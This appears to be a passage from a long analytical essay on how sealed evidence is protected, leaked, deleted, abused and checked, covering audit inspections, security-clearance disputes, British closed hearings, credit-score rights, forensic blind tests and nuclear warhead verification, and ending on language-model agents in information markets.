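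If a firm knows which audits will be inspected, the inspection is spoiled, because a sample is only informative if the firm can't treat it differently from the rest. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits and 400 are deficient. An inspector who chooses 50 at random will find about 20 deficient ones. If the firm learns which 50 were chosen and repairs the deficient ones, the inspector will find none, although about 380 audits are still deficient. A firm that doesn't know the list has to improve all its audits to get the same result.

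In its 2016 inspections of KPMG, the PCAOB did not criticize how the firm had checked banks' general provisions for bad loans, which had been a regular weakness. It even cited two of the audits as examples to learn from. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks' audits and found problems with bad-loan provisions in six. The inspectors may have looked harder the second time, but the difference is large.

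In February 2017 KPMG obtained a list of 47 audits still under way, so it had more room to improve the papers than in 2016. A partner who received a warning became suspicious, and the firm's management reported the matter to the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training tests. Some auditors had edited a web link to lower the pass mark and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

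Prosecutors won convictions or guilty pleas from all six people criminally charged, and one served eight months in prison. But in 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential information isn't "property" under the fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that courts have since thrown out the convictions or allowed prosecutors to drop the charges.

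An inspection list has to stay secret only until the inspection starts, so it should be easier to protect than a clearance file. KPMG has made such a list less useful by locking its audit papers within two business days of publishing its opinion, rather than 45 days. Gujarat's repeat measurements had similar protection because the checkers arrived without warning.

### Leaks that the rules allow

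Even without a break-in, evidence can also reach people the subject never expected to see it. American employers may look at a job applicant's credit report if the applicant agrees in writing, although some states restrict this. Someone who badly needs the job may not feel able to refuse. Lenders use credit reports to predict missed payments, but a report that does this well may be a poor guide to whether someone will steal from an employer. A person could also lose a job, fall behind on a loan and then be unable to get another job because of the missed payments.

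Certifiers also pass information to each other. The public notice for OPM's investigation files lists credit bureaus, tax authorities and medical records among the sources. A mistake that a borrower gets removed from a credit file may therefore remain in an old clearance file. Agencies that receive an investigation report can keep their own copy for as long as the person is "of interest" to them for an authorised purpose. For some of this material, OPM has exempted itself from a duty to tell people who has received their information.

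The permitted uses of sealed files also tend to grow. In January 2026 the Department of the Army reissued the notice for files it had created to process security clearances. The new version allows more sharing outside the Defense Department. In Britain, Parliament forced the release of papers about Peter Mandelson's vetting, and police are investigating the case.

Some reuse is valuable. Comparing pilots' medical forms with disability records exposed lies, and OPM's notice allows researchers to use old files to study how well investigations work. But a person who answered questions in 2010 couldn't have considered uses that officials added in 2026. Limiting new uses to evidence provided after officials add them would be fairer and give future applicants less reason to withhold information.

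### Storing evidence separately

Storing files separately should limit what one thief can take, but only if the systems are really separate. OPM kept 4.2 million personnel records in another department's data centre, but the two networks were connected. The hackers who had taken the background files reached those records in December 2014.

A certifier can also store notes under code numbers and keep the list of names elsewhere. This would have made blackmail harder at Vastaamo if the hacker had found only the notes, although therapy notes often contain enough detail to identify someone.

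Employers sometimes fail to keep medical evidence separate from ordinary staff records. A Finnish investigation found that the ferry company Viking Line had stored employees' diagnoses with other employment data, according to datepersonale.md, a data protection site. One former employee complained that the company had kept health data for 20 years and that some of the diagnoses were wrong. The regulator fined Viking Line €230,000.

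### Deleting evidence after the verdict

Deletion is the only one of these defences that still works after a thief gets in. If a certifier has a constant yearly chance h of losing all its files, the chance that thieves get a particular file within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If h, the yearly chance that a file gets out, is 2%, which is only a guess, the chance of a leak is 2% for a file kept for one year, 28% for 16 years and 40% for 25 years. The American clearance files kept for 25 years are the potentially damaging ones, so the people with the most to lose from a leak are also the most likely to suffer one.

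The American background check system for gun buyers deletes most information about approved buyers almost immediately. A licensed dealer asks the FBI's system whether a sale can go ahead, and the system searches for anything that disqualifies the buyer. The FBI used to keep records of approved sales for up to 90 days. A rule published in the Federal Register (2004) required the FBI to destroy almost everything about an approved buyer before the next day of operations, leaving little more than a transaction number and a date. Supporters of quick deletion feared that the records could become a national register of gun owners.

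Those records had helped correct false passes. GAO's *Gun Control* (2002) examined the likely effects of deleting the records the next day. FBI officials told GAO that in four months of 2001 they had used records older than a day to begin more than 100 attempts to recover guns from buyers the system had wrongly approved. Next-day deletion would have made those buyers much harder for the FBI to find.

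Deletion can also get in the way of appeals. People in Britain can ask for their vetting data under the Cabinet Office's *Obtaining personal information held by UKSV* (2020), but they can get it only if somebody still has it. A subject whose evidence is gone may have to retake the examination, and can't show that the first examiner misread an answer. The gun rule largely avoids this problem because it deletes the records of people who passed and keeps those of people who failed. Buyers whom the FBI has wrongly delayed or refused can also ask it to keep information about them to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

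Most appeals probably come within a year or two, so a certifier could delete many files soon after the appeal deadline. Measuring the certifier's errors can take much longer. The FBI caught Aldrich Ames eight years after he passed his first polygraph as a spy. An agency that had destroyed his charts after a year couldn't have reviewed them to find what its examiner had missed.

Keeping a random 2% of files for the long term would solve this for some certifiers. A lender with a million borrowers, 5% of whom default, would still have about 1,000 defaults to study. It would hardly help an agency that screens for spies. In the National Research Council's example, eight spies pass the lenient polygraph, and a 2% sample would have only a 15% chance of including any of them. A security agency that wants to learn from its worst mistakes has to keep nearly all its files and accept the risk that another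 government will steal them.

A certifier may also have its own reasons to delete files, as Arthur Andersen did when its staff destroyed Enron documents. A deletion schedule is therefore safer if someone else sets it in advance and can suspend it as soon as an inquiry begins.

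## How has the power to refuse been abused, and how can the person judged fight back?

Someone who can't see the evidence against them can't easily show that it is weak, or that there isn't any. This makes refusal based on sealed evidence a convenient way to punish people. American officials used security rules to remove gay employees in the 1950s, and have recently revoked the clearances of lawyers who represented clients they disliked.

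### The removal of gay employees

In April 1953 President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10450, which listed "sexual perversion" among the reasons to consider a federal employee a security risk. Agencies had already begun removing gay staff. In 1950 a State Department official told senators that 91 employees in a "shady category", most of them gay, had left while under investigation. The department eventually removed about 1,000 people, and historians estimate that the whole government removed between 5,000 and tens of thousands. An exact count is impossible because many people resigned as soon as an investigator confronted them.

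Officials justified excluding gay employees by saying they could be blackmailed. But the threat of exposure was powerful largely because exposed employees would lose their jobs. A Senate committee investigated the danger in 1950 and couldn't name one American who had been blackmailed into spying because they were gay. It relied on the case of an Austrian officer who had died in 1913. In 1957 an internal Navy report found no sound basis for treating gay people as a security risk, but the Navy kept it secret until the 1970s.

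Investigators often had their facts right in these cases. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service fired in 1957, was gay, so a chance to correct his file wouldn't have saved his job. He needed the rule to change, and his attempt to change it through the courts failed. The government dropped its general ban on employing gay people in 1975, but agencies could still refuse a clearance solely because of someone's sexual orientation until a presidential order prohibited it in 1995.

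### J. Robert Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, did at least get a hearing. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suspended his clearance over his past communist associations and opposition to a rushed hydrogen bomb programme. He also had a real lapse to explain, because in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's hint that scientists could pass information to the Soviet Union.

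A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance, so they had to leave the room when the board discussed classified matters, and the AEC's lawyer could surprise him with documents his side had never seen. The FBI was also listening to his conversations with his lawyers and reporting on them to the AEC's chairman, so the prosecution knew the defence's plans.

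The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The AEC's commissioners agreed by 4–1 on 29 June, one day before the clearance was due to expire along with his consulting contract. If they had only wanted to keep secrets from him, they could have let it expire. The AEC also published almost 1,000 pages of testimony after telling witnesses it would stay confidential.

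In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

### What will an American court review?

William Greene earned $18,000 a year as general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to classified information because of what unnamed informants had said about his links to communists. He lost his job and ended up working as a draftsman for $4,400 a year.

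In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court stressed the importance of letting people confront the evidence against them. An informant may misremember, or may have a grudge that questioning would reveal. The Court noted that even the boards judging these cases normally read only an investigator's summary and didn't know who the informants were.

But the Court held only that neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised a system that denied people in Greene's position the right to confront informants. It didn't rule that the Constitution gives all of them that right. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and some opportunity to question witnesses, with exceptions for confidential informants. Contractors' employees still get a fuller hearing than many people who work directly for the government.

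*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) made the refusal of a security clearance much harder to challenge. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to a board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether his job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but not whether the Navy had judged him correctly.

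The Court reasoned that a clearance decision predicts what someone might do with secrets, and that outsiders are badly placed to make that prediction. It also wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that judges should be reluctant to interfere unless Congress says otherwise.

*Egan* left unclear whether courts could hear constitutional claims. Later in 1988 the Court allowed a gay CIA employee, whom the agency had dismissed as a security threat, to argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. Lawyers now dispute how far that exception reaches.

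### Clearances revoked since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum revoking the clearances of several political opponents and critics. It also covered Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, and 14 other people, according to Cappelletti's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). That August the director of national intelligence named 37 more people on social media, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026).

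Trump also signed executive orders against four law firms: Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended their lawyers' security clearances and sought to restrict the firms' access to federal buildings and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. District judges struck down all four orders in 2025. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the series of orders as aimed at firms that "did not bow" to the administration's political orthodoxy.

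Zaid sued in May 2025. His lawyers, Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues, point out in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid* (2026) that the government doesn't dispute that it made no individual assessment of him. The government also gave the trial judge no reason for the revocation other than the clients he had represented.

That December, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). He began from the principle that officials may not use their power to retaliate against people for their speech. He also found that Zaid would probably win on his claims about fair procedure and the right to counsel. Zaid got his clearance back in January 2026, though the government could still revoke it for other reasons through the normal process.

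The government appealed. It argues that the Constitution leaves access to classified information to the executive, so judges may not second-guess the President's choices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025) reports that in the trial court the government had called Zaid's clearance "a quintessential political question", a legal term for a matter that courts must leave to elected officials.

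Serious arguments support this view. A President may need to cut off someone's access immediately, on evidence too sensitive to show a court. Many clearance holders have criticised the government at some point, and if each could sue for retaliation, officials might have to reveal their real reasons to defend themselves. A judge who wrongly restored a clearance could also do irreversible damage.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard Zaid's case and the law firms' cases on 14 May 2026. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the government's lawyer told the judges that they couldn't review a clearance revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. Under that argument, a President could bring back the 1950s ban on gay employees holding clearances, and no court could review it.

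Critics reply that a court can examine how officials reached a decision without weighing the secret evidence behind it. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit allowed challenges to the "constitutionality of the methods used" in clearance cases. Lowell and colleagues argue that revoking a whole list of clearances without reviewing anyone is open to such a challenge. Paul Clement, who spoke for the law firms, said the President had bypassed the government's usual 13-step analysis. The judges questioned whether the orders were a defensible use of presidential authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

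The critics have the better argument in Zaid's case, because the government made no secret assessment for a judge to misunderstand or expose. But winning on these grounds wouldn't help much against a more careful official. Trump announced his targets publicly, whereas someone else with the same motive could open an investigation, find an unpaid tax bill and revoke the clearance under the guideline on finances.

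People with more ordinary complaints tend to lose. A former Department of Homeland Security employee claimed that the department had stalled his clearance in retaliation for an earlier disability complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court cited *Egan* in upholding the dismissal of the lawsuit. Courts are more willing to insist on a right to appeal within the government. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided court upheld an order allowing such appeals by intelligence officers who lost their jobs over diversity-related assignments.

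The case of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, is less clear-cut than Zaid's. Newspapers had quoted Kendall's concerns about how quickly the government was converting a jet from Qatar for the President's use. In August 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson announced on social media that Kendall had disclosed classified information about Air Force One and had lost his clearance. Kendall denies disclosing classified information. Zaid, who is representing him, told Military Times that the Pentagon didn't identify the information or provide the written statement of reasons that a contractor would usually receive. Zaid plans a joint lawsuit for several people in the same position.

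Unlike Zaid, Kendall faces an allegation that, if true, would justify revoking a clearance. The Pentagon may also have a good reason not to publicly identify a sentence that revealed secret information, but Kendall can't rebut the charge without knowing which sentence is at issue.

Revoking lawyers' clearances also weakens their clients. Oppenheimer's lawyers had to leave the room because they weren't cleared, and a whistleblower's lawyer without a clearance has much the same problem. If the government can remove the clearances of lawyers who oppose it, it can choose who challenges its sealed evidence.

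### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts have a way to test secret evidence without showing it to the person it concerns. Parliament introduced it for immigration cases in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised the previous system, and extended it to civil lawsuits in 2013. The details vary between courts, but it works roughly like this:

1. The government asks for a closed hearing on the grounds that disclosing some of its evidence would harm national security.
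2. A government law officer appoints a *special advocate*, a security-cleared barrister who represents the excluded person's interests but isn't their lawyer.
3. The special advocate can talk freely with the person and their own lawyers until the government hands over the secret evidence.
4. After that, the special advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object. The person may still write to the special advocate, who can do little more than confirm that the letter arrived.
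5. The special advocate argues for moving evidence into the open. If the judge agrees and the government still refuses to disclose it, the government may have to stop relying on it.
6. The person and their lawyers leave the courtroom, and the special advocate questions the government's witnesses.
7. The judge issues an open ruling and, if necessary, a closed one that the person never reads.

Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance in 2006 after police arrested his brother and cousin in an investigation into a plot to blow up airliners. The police released his brother without charge, and nobody suggested that Tariq was involved. He claimed that the Home Office had discriminated against him because of his race and religion. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that an employment tribunal could use a closed hearing and didn't have to give him even a summary of the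 secret evidence.

People facing a curfew or similar government restrictions have stronger rights. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government must tell them enough about the allegations for them to give their special advocate useful instructions. The judges in Tariq's case thought he had less at stake, although losing a clearance can end a career.

Special advocates can find mistakes. In 2006 a barrister who happened to be working on two immigration cases noticed that the government's secret evidence in one contradicted its evidence in the other about who had used a false passport. A barrister who saw only one of the files would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

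Yet special advocates are among the procedure's sharpest critics. In 2011, 57 of them signed a response to the government's proposal to extend closed hearings, calling the procedure "inherently unfair". They said they rarely asked permission to speak to the excluded person, partly because a question might reveal their tactics to the government. They also had no practical way to call their own witnesses. If a secret report places someone at a meeting, the special advocate can question whether the source is reliable but can't ask the person where they were that day.

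Supporters of closed hearings argue that without them, the government might have to settle a lawsuit it could have won, or a claimant like Tariq might get no hearing at all. Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the 2013 law, took a more favourable view of the procedure in 2022 but recommended more support for special advocates.

### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Americans who are denied credit have much stronger rights than those who lose a security clearance. They can get a free copy of their credit file and dispute anything in it, and the credit bureau must usually investigate within 30 days. The lender must also give its main reasons, and "you didn't reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. This evidence is easier to disclose because most of it comes from banks, which don't need protection from the applicant as an informant might.

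These rights still leave the formula secret. The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions computers make about people without meaningful human involvement, and entitles people to information about the logic behind them. For years it was unclear whether this covered credit bureaus. A bureau could say the lender had made the decision, while the lender knew only the score and couldn't explain it.

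In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A lender can still dispute that it drew strongly on the score by saying that its staff also considered other things.

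An Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

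If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria couldn't rule out access in every case involving trade secrets. The process resembles a closed hearing, except that the company's secrecy doesn't automatically cancel the customer's right to an explanation.

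EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 let borrowers give their own view of an automated credit assessment and ask for a person to review it. SCHUFA has announced a simpler score built from twelve criteria, which people should be able to check themselves. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to rely on automated decisions when agreeing contracts.

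### How much evidence does each remedy expose?

The table runs from the remedy that exposes the least evidence to the one that exposes the most.

| Remedy | What leaves the seal | What it can correct | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban certain grounds for refusal | Nothing | Openly discriminatory rules | The same prejudice under another heading |
| Let a court check the procedure | The steps officials took | Blanket revocations, skipped reviews | A proper-looking review with a bad motive |
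| Let a judge read the file in private | The file, to one outsider | Missing evidence, unlawful reasons | Facts that only the subject knows |
| Add a special advocate | The file, to two outsiders | Contradictions, unreliable sources, needless secrecy | Facts that only the subject knows |
| Give the subject a summary or reasons | The main allegations | Mistaken identity, events with an innocent explanation | Errors in details that the summary leaves out |
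| Let the subject read and correct the file | The records and often their sources | Wrong or outdated records | A bad formula or an unfair rule |
| Let the subject question witnesses | The evidence and who supplied it | Lies and faulty memories | An unfair rule |

Suppose an informant says that a government clerk met a foreign spy in Vienna on 3 May. A judge or special advocate might notice that the informant has been wrong before, but only the clerk can tell them that she spent that day in a hospital in Leeds. She could probably clear herself if she were told the date and the city, without the informant's name. But if she really is a spy, and very few people could have known about the meeting, even the date might reveal to her who the informant is.

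A short summary therefore seems to correct the most mistakes with the least exposure, provided it doesn't give away a source. It does little against deliberate abuse, because Kameny and Zaid both already knew why the government had acted against them. They needed someone independent with the power to reverse the decision, and only Zaid found a judge willing to do that.

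## Can a certifier be checked, or replaced by a machine, without opening the files?

Courts and special advocates examine one verdict at a time, usually after somebody complains. Assessing a certifier's routine work requires checking routine cases, so the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reads a sample of auditors' sealed files. Forensic laboratories can check routine work without opening any real file. Physicists and computer scientists have tried to replace the human examiner with a machine that can't reveal the evidence it processes.

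### How the PCAOB re-examines audits

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. In 2025 it inspected 64 of Deloitte's audits, according to its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). It chose 48 mainly because they seemed risky, 12 at random, and 4 for a team studying current problems, such as work the firm had sent to offshore centres. Inspectors read only part of each file, usually the part they expect to be hardest.

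The main result is the share of audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Deloitte had three such audits. In one, it hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in part of a consumer goods company.

The deficiency rate across all firms rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). It has since halved. The table combines the latest totals from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) with each firm's figures from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

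| Share of inspected audits with a deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The accounts may be right even if the auditor didn't do enough to find out, so a deficient audit isn't necessarily a false pass. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from a group that represents audit firms, says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. But the inspectors can't see the company's books or question its managers. They have only the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong.

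The rates also don't describe a firm's audits as a whole, because inspectors chose most of the sample for looking risky. The randomly picked audits are more representative, but there are few of them. Inspectors found no deficiencies in the 24 Deloitte audits they picked at random in 2024 and 2025. But if 12% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include no deficient audits about one time in twenty.

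Firms prepare for inspections too. Demetrios Logothetis, who became the PCAOB's chairman in February 2026 after 40 years at EY, has said that firms work out which clients the PCAOB is likely to choose and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). Guessing well is legal and gives a firm some of the advantage that KPMG once got from a stolen list.

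### Better audits or a softer inspector?

EY credits its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, is sceptical and puts the odds that chance alone produced EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%, rather than 8%.

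Over the same period, the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The previous chair was "forced out" in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), and the year's penalties fell by half. The PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases that year before the chair left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). In August 2026 it announced plans to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Two weeks later it eased a new standard on firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

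None of this proves that anyone softened an inspection report. The law gives a firm 30 days to object to a draft and another 30 to ask the SEC for a review, and the CLS post suggests that firms used this process to persuade the board or the SEC to remove findings. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated 21 May and EY's 22 July, which would fit a long argument over EY's. But the law keeps objections and replies secret, and the post describes its explanation as speculation.

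Other figures don't settle the matter either. The rates had already fallen in the 2024 inspections, whose results the PCAOB published before its chair left. For foreign members of the global audit networks, the PCAOB's deficiency rate rose slightly in 2025, from 24% to 26%. That rise is hard to explain if inspectors went easy on everybody, but they could have gone easy on only the large American firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that regulators around the world found faults in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 34%, so the American firms' improvement can't simply be part of a global one. Some of the progress is probably real. If the law allows it, the PCAOB could clear up much of the doubt by publishing how many findings disappear between draft and final reports, without naming any company.

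### The inspector's own seal

The PCAOB also looks at a firm's quality controls, meaning its system for training staff, accepting clients and reviewing work. The law seals any criticisms of these controls for twelve months. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, the criticisms stay secret permanently. Otherwise, the board publishes them. The PCAOB (2025) unsealed parts of 11 reports in one batch that February, and the PCAOB (2026) unsealed parts of two more in September.

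The best argument for this arrangement is that it gives firms a reason to fix their weaknesses, because a firm can admit a weakness and avoid embarrassment by fixing it. A firm that expected publication whatever it did would have more reason to dispute each criticism and less reason to hurry. It would also worry that investors' lawyers would quote the inspectors in court.

However, investors keep relying on a firm whose faults the regulator already knows about. In early 2025, Deloitte signed many of the audits covered in its latest inspection report, and any criticism of its quality controls can't become public before May 2027. The wait can be longer. In October 2011, the PCAOB unsealed criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. Outsiders also can't tell a firm with no serious weaknesses from one that has fixed them or still has months left to fix them. But a company can ask its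 own auditor about sealed criticisms, and the law doesn't stop the auditor from answering.

Even publication is only a limited judgement of a firm. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that publication doesn't compare the firm with others or reflect fixes made after the deadline.

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (June 2026), Logothetis proposed making quality controls the main subject of inspections, with individual audits serving mostly to confirm how the controls work in practice. He compares this to the FAA, which he says checks an airline's maintenance system instead of a few dozen of its planes. This is a sensible way to find the cause of bad audits, but the seal would matter more because inspectors' effort would move from the part of the report that the public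 can read to the part that the law hides. Logothetis has promised not to make findings less visible. Whether that is possible depends on how much the PCAOB can publish about individual audits without revealing the sealed criticisms behind them.

### Tests that look like real cases

In a *blind proficiency test*, someone who knows the right answer slips an invented case into an examiner's normal work. The examiner doesn't know which case is the test, so they can't prepare specially for it. Because the case is invented, nobody has to open a real subject's file to check the result.

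The Houston Forensic Science Center took over the city's troubled police laboratory in 2014 and began testing its analysts with mock evidence the following year. Its quality staff prepare items such as a fingerprint from a known person or cartridge cases from a known gun, package them as the police would, invent the paperwork and submit them through the usual channels. Analysts who spot a fake can win a coffee-shop gift card, so the quality staff learn when their fakes aren't good enough.

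Gardner, Neuman and Kelley studied about two and a half years of the fingerprint tests, covering 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but other mistakes were more common. When the right person was in the database, only 42% of computer searches listed them as a candidate. A laboratory that tested only its examiners' final comparisons would have missed these failed searches.

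Firearms examiners reported no wrong conclusions in 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 40% of the comparisons where a definite answer existed. Some of the bullets were in poor condition, so those calls may have been right. Still, a certifier can avoid errors by declining to decide, and if it reports only its error rate, it will look better than it is.

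The numbers are also small. A laboratory that wrongly matched prints in 2% of such cases would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 144 of them.

Blind tests could help certifiers whose failures are rare. An agency that screens for spies could send in 100 people with invented secrets and count how many pass. Realistic tests are hard to make, though. A pretend spy doesn't fear prison, and a false identity that survives months of record checks would take a lot of work to create. A blind test of an auditor would need a whole fake company. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were more practical because real chimneys could be measured again. A blind test of a crime laboratory may need only a bullet and a form, yet only about 10% of publicly funded American crime laboratories used blind tests in 2014.

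### A device that shows only a light

Nuclear disarmament has an extreme version of the sealed evidence problem. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector needs to know that the object in the container is a warhead, not a decoy. But the measurements that would show this could also reveal how to build a warhead, and the host country has a duty under international law not to help others build one.

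An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurements and hides them. The US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes together. A typical one works like this:

1. The host brings out a closed container, and the two sides place a radiation detector next to it.
2. The detector records the gamma rays or neutrons that come out, which carry detailed information about the material inside.
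3. A computer in a shielded box compares the readings with thresholds that both sides have agreed, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.
4. A green light comes on if the object meets every threshold, and a red one if it doesn't.
5. The box erases its readings.

Each side has reason to suspect a box built by the other. The host worries that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green.

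One answer is for the host to build several identical copies of the machine, say ten. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigs one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it, but if the host rigs more than one, the inspector will take home at least one of them. The host keeps the box that has been near a warhead, so nothing secret leaves the site. This works only if the inspector would recognise a rigged box after taking it apart, which is very hard with a modern chip containing billions of transistors. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II. It has only a few thousand transistors, and it was designed in the 1970s, before anyone could have planned to use it to cheat on a future treaty.

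A green light shows only that the measurements met the thresholds, so a host could pass by putting the right amount of plutonium in a plain metal can.

### Proving that two warheads match

In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed from the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Their method uses detectors made of small tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles.

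1. The inspector obtains one warhead that is almost certainly real, for example by choosing a deployed missile at random. This is the template.
2. The host, in private, works out how many bubbles each detector would gain from neutrons passing through the template, and puts in enough bubbles beforehand to bring every total to the same number, say 5,000. A detector that would gain 1,200 starts with 3,800.
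3. The host prepares two such sets of detectors. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test.
4. The two sides send a beam of neutrons through both objects.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000. If they differ, some show too many or too few.

An honest host reveals nothing, because the inspector could have written down the result in advance. A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors to suit a decoy, but there would be only a 50% chance that the inspector put that set behind the decoy. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of cheating undetected would be below 0.1%. The bubble detectors are also easier to trust than a computer, since they have no electronics in which to hide anything.

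The 2014 paper tested this by computer simulation. Two years later, Glaser, Goldston and colleagues showed that it worked with real neutrons, although the objects were patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. The protection applies only when the objects match, so if a real warhead is slightly out of position, the uneven counts could reveal something about its design. The test shows that two objects are the same, so if the template is a decoy, every similar decoy will pass.

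Cryptographers can similarly prove statements about data without revealing the data. A cryptocurrency exchange can let customers check that it has counted their deposits without publishing everyone's balance. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an online essay, argues that companies and governments have no legitimate reason to refuse a check that demonstrably protects their secrets, and that "refusal is a confession". It cites FTX, an exchange that ignored such proofs before it collapsed in 2022. Many other exchanges hadn't adopted them either, so treating FTX's choice as a confession is partly hindsight. Zero-knowledge proofs also don't suit a claim such as "this borrower is honest", because, as the essay accepts, they are currently suited to small amounts of data that are already known to be authentic and that an algorithm can interpret.

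### Examiners that read and forget

A language model can answer looser questions, and its operator can erase what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) applies this to an old problem in selling information. Buyers can't judge a document without reading it, but once they've read it, they no longer need to pay.

In a simulated market, the buyer sends an AI agent with a question and a budget. Sellers' agents reply with whole passages and prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages and pays for the ones worth having, and the system deletes the rest from the agent's memory. The buyer sees an answer based only on what the agent bought.

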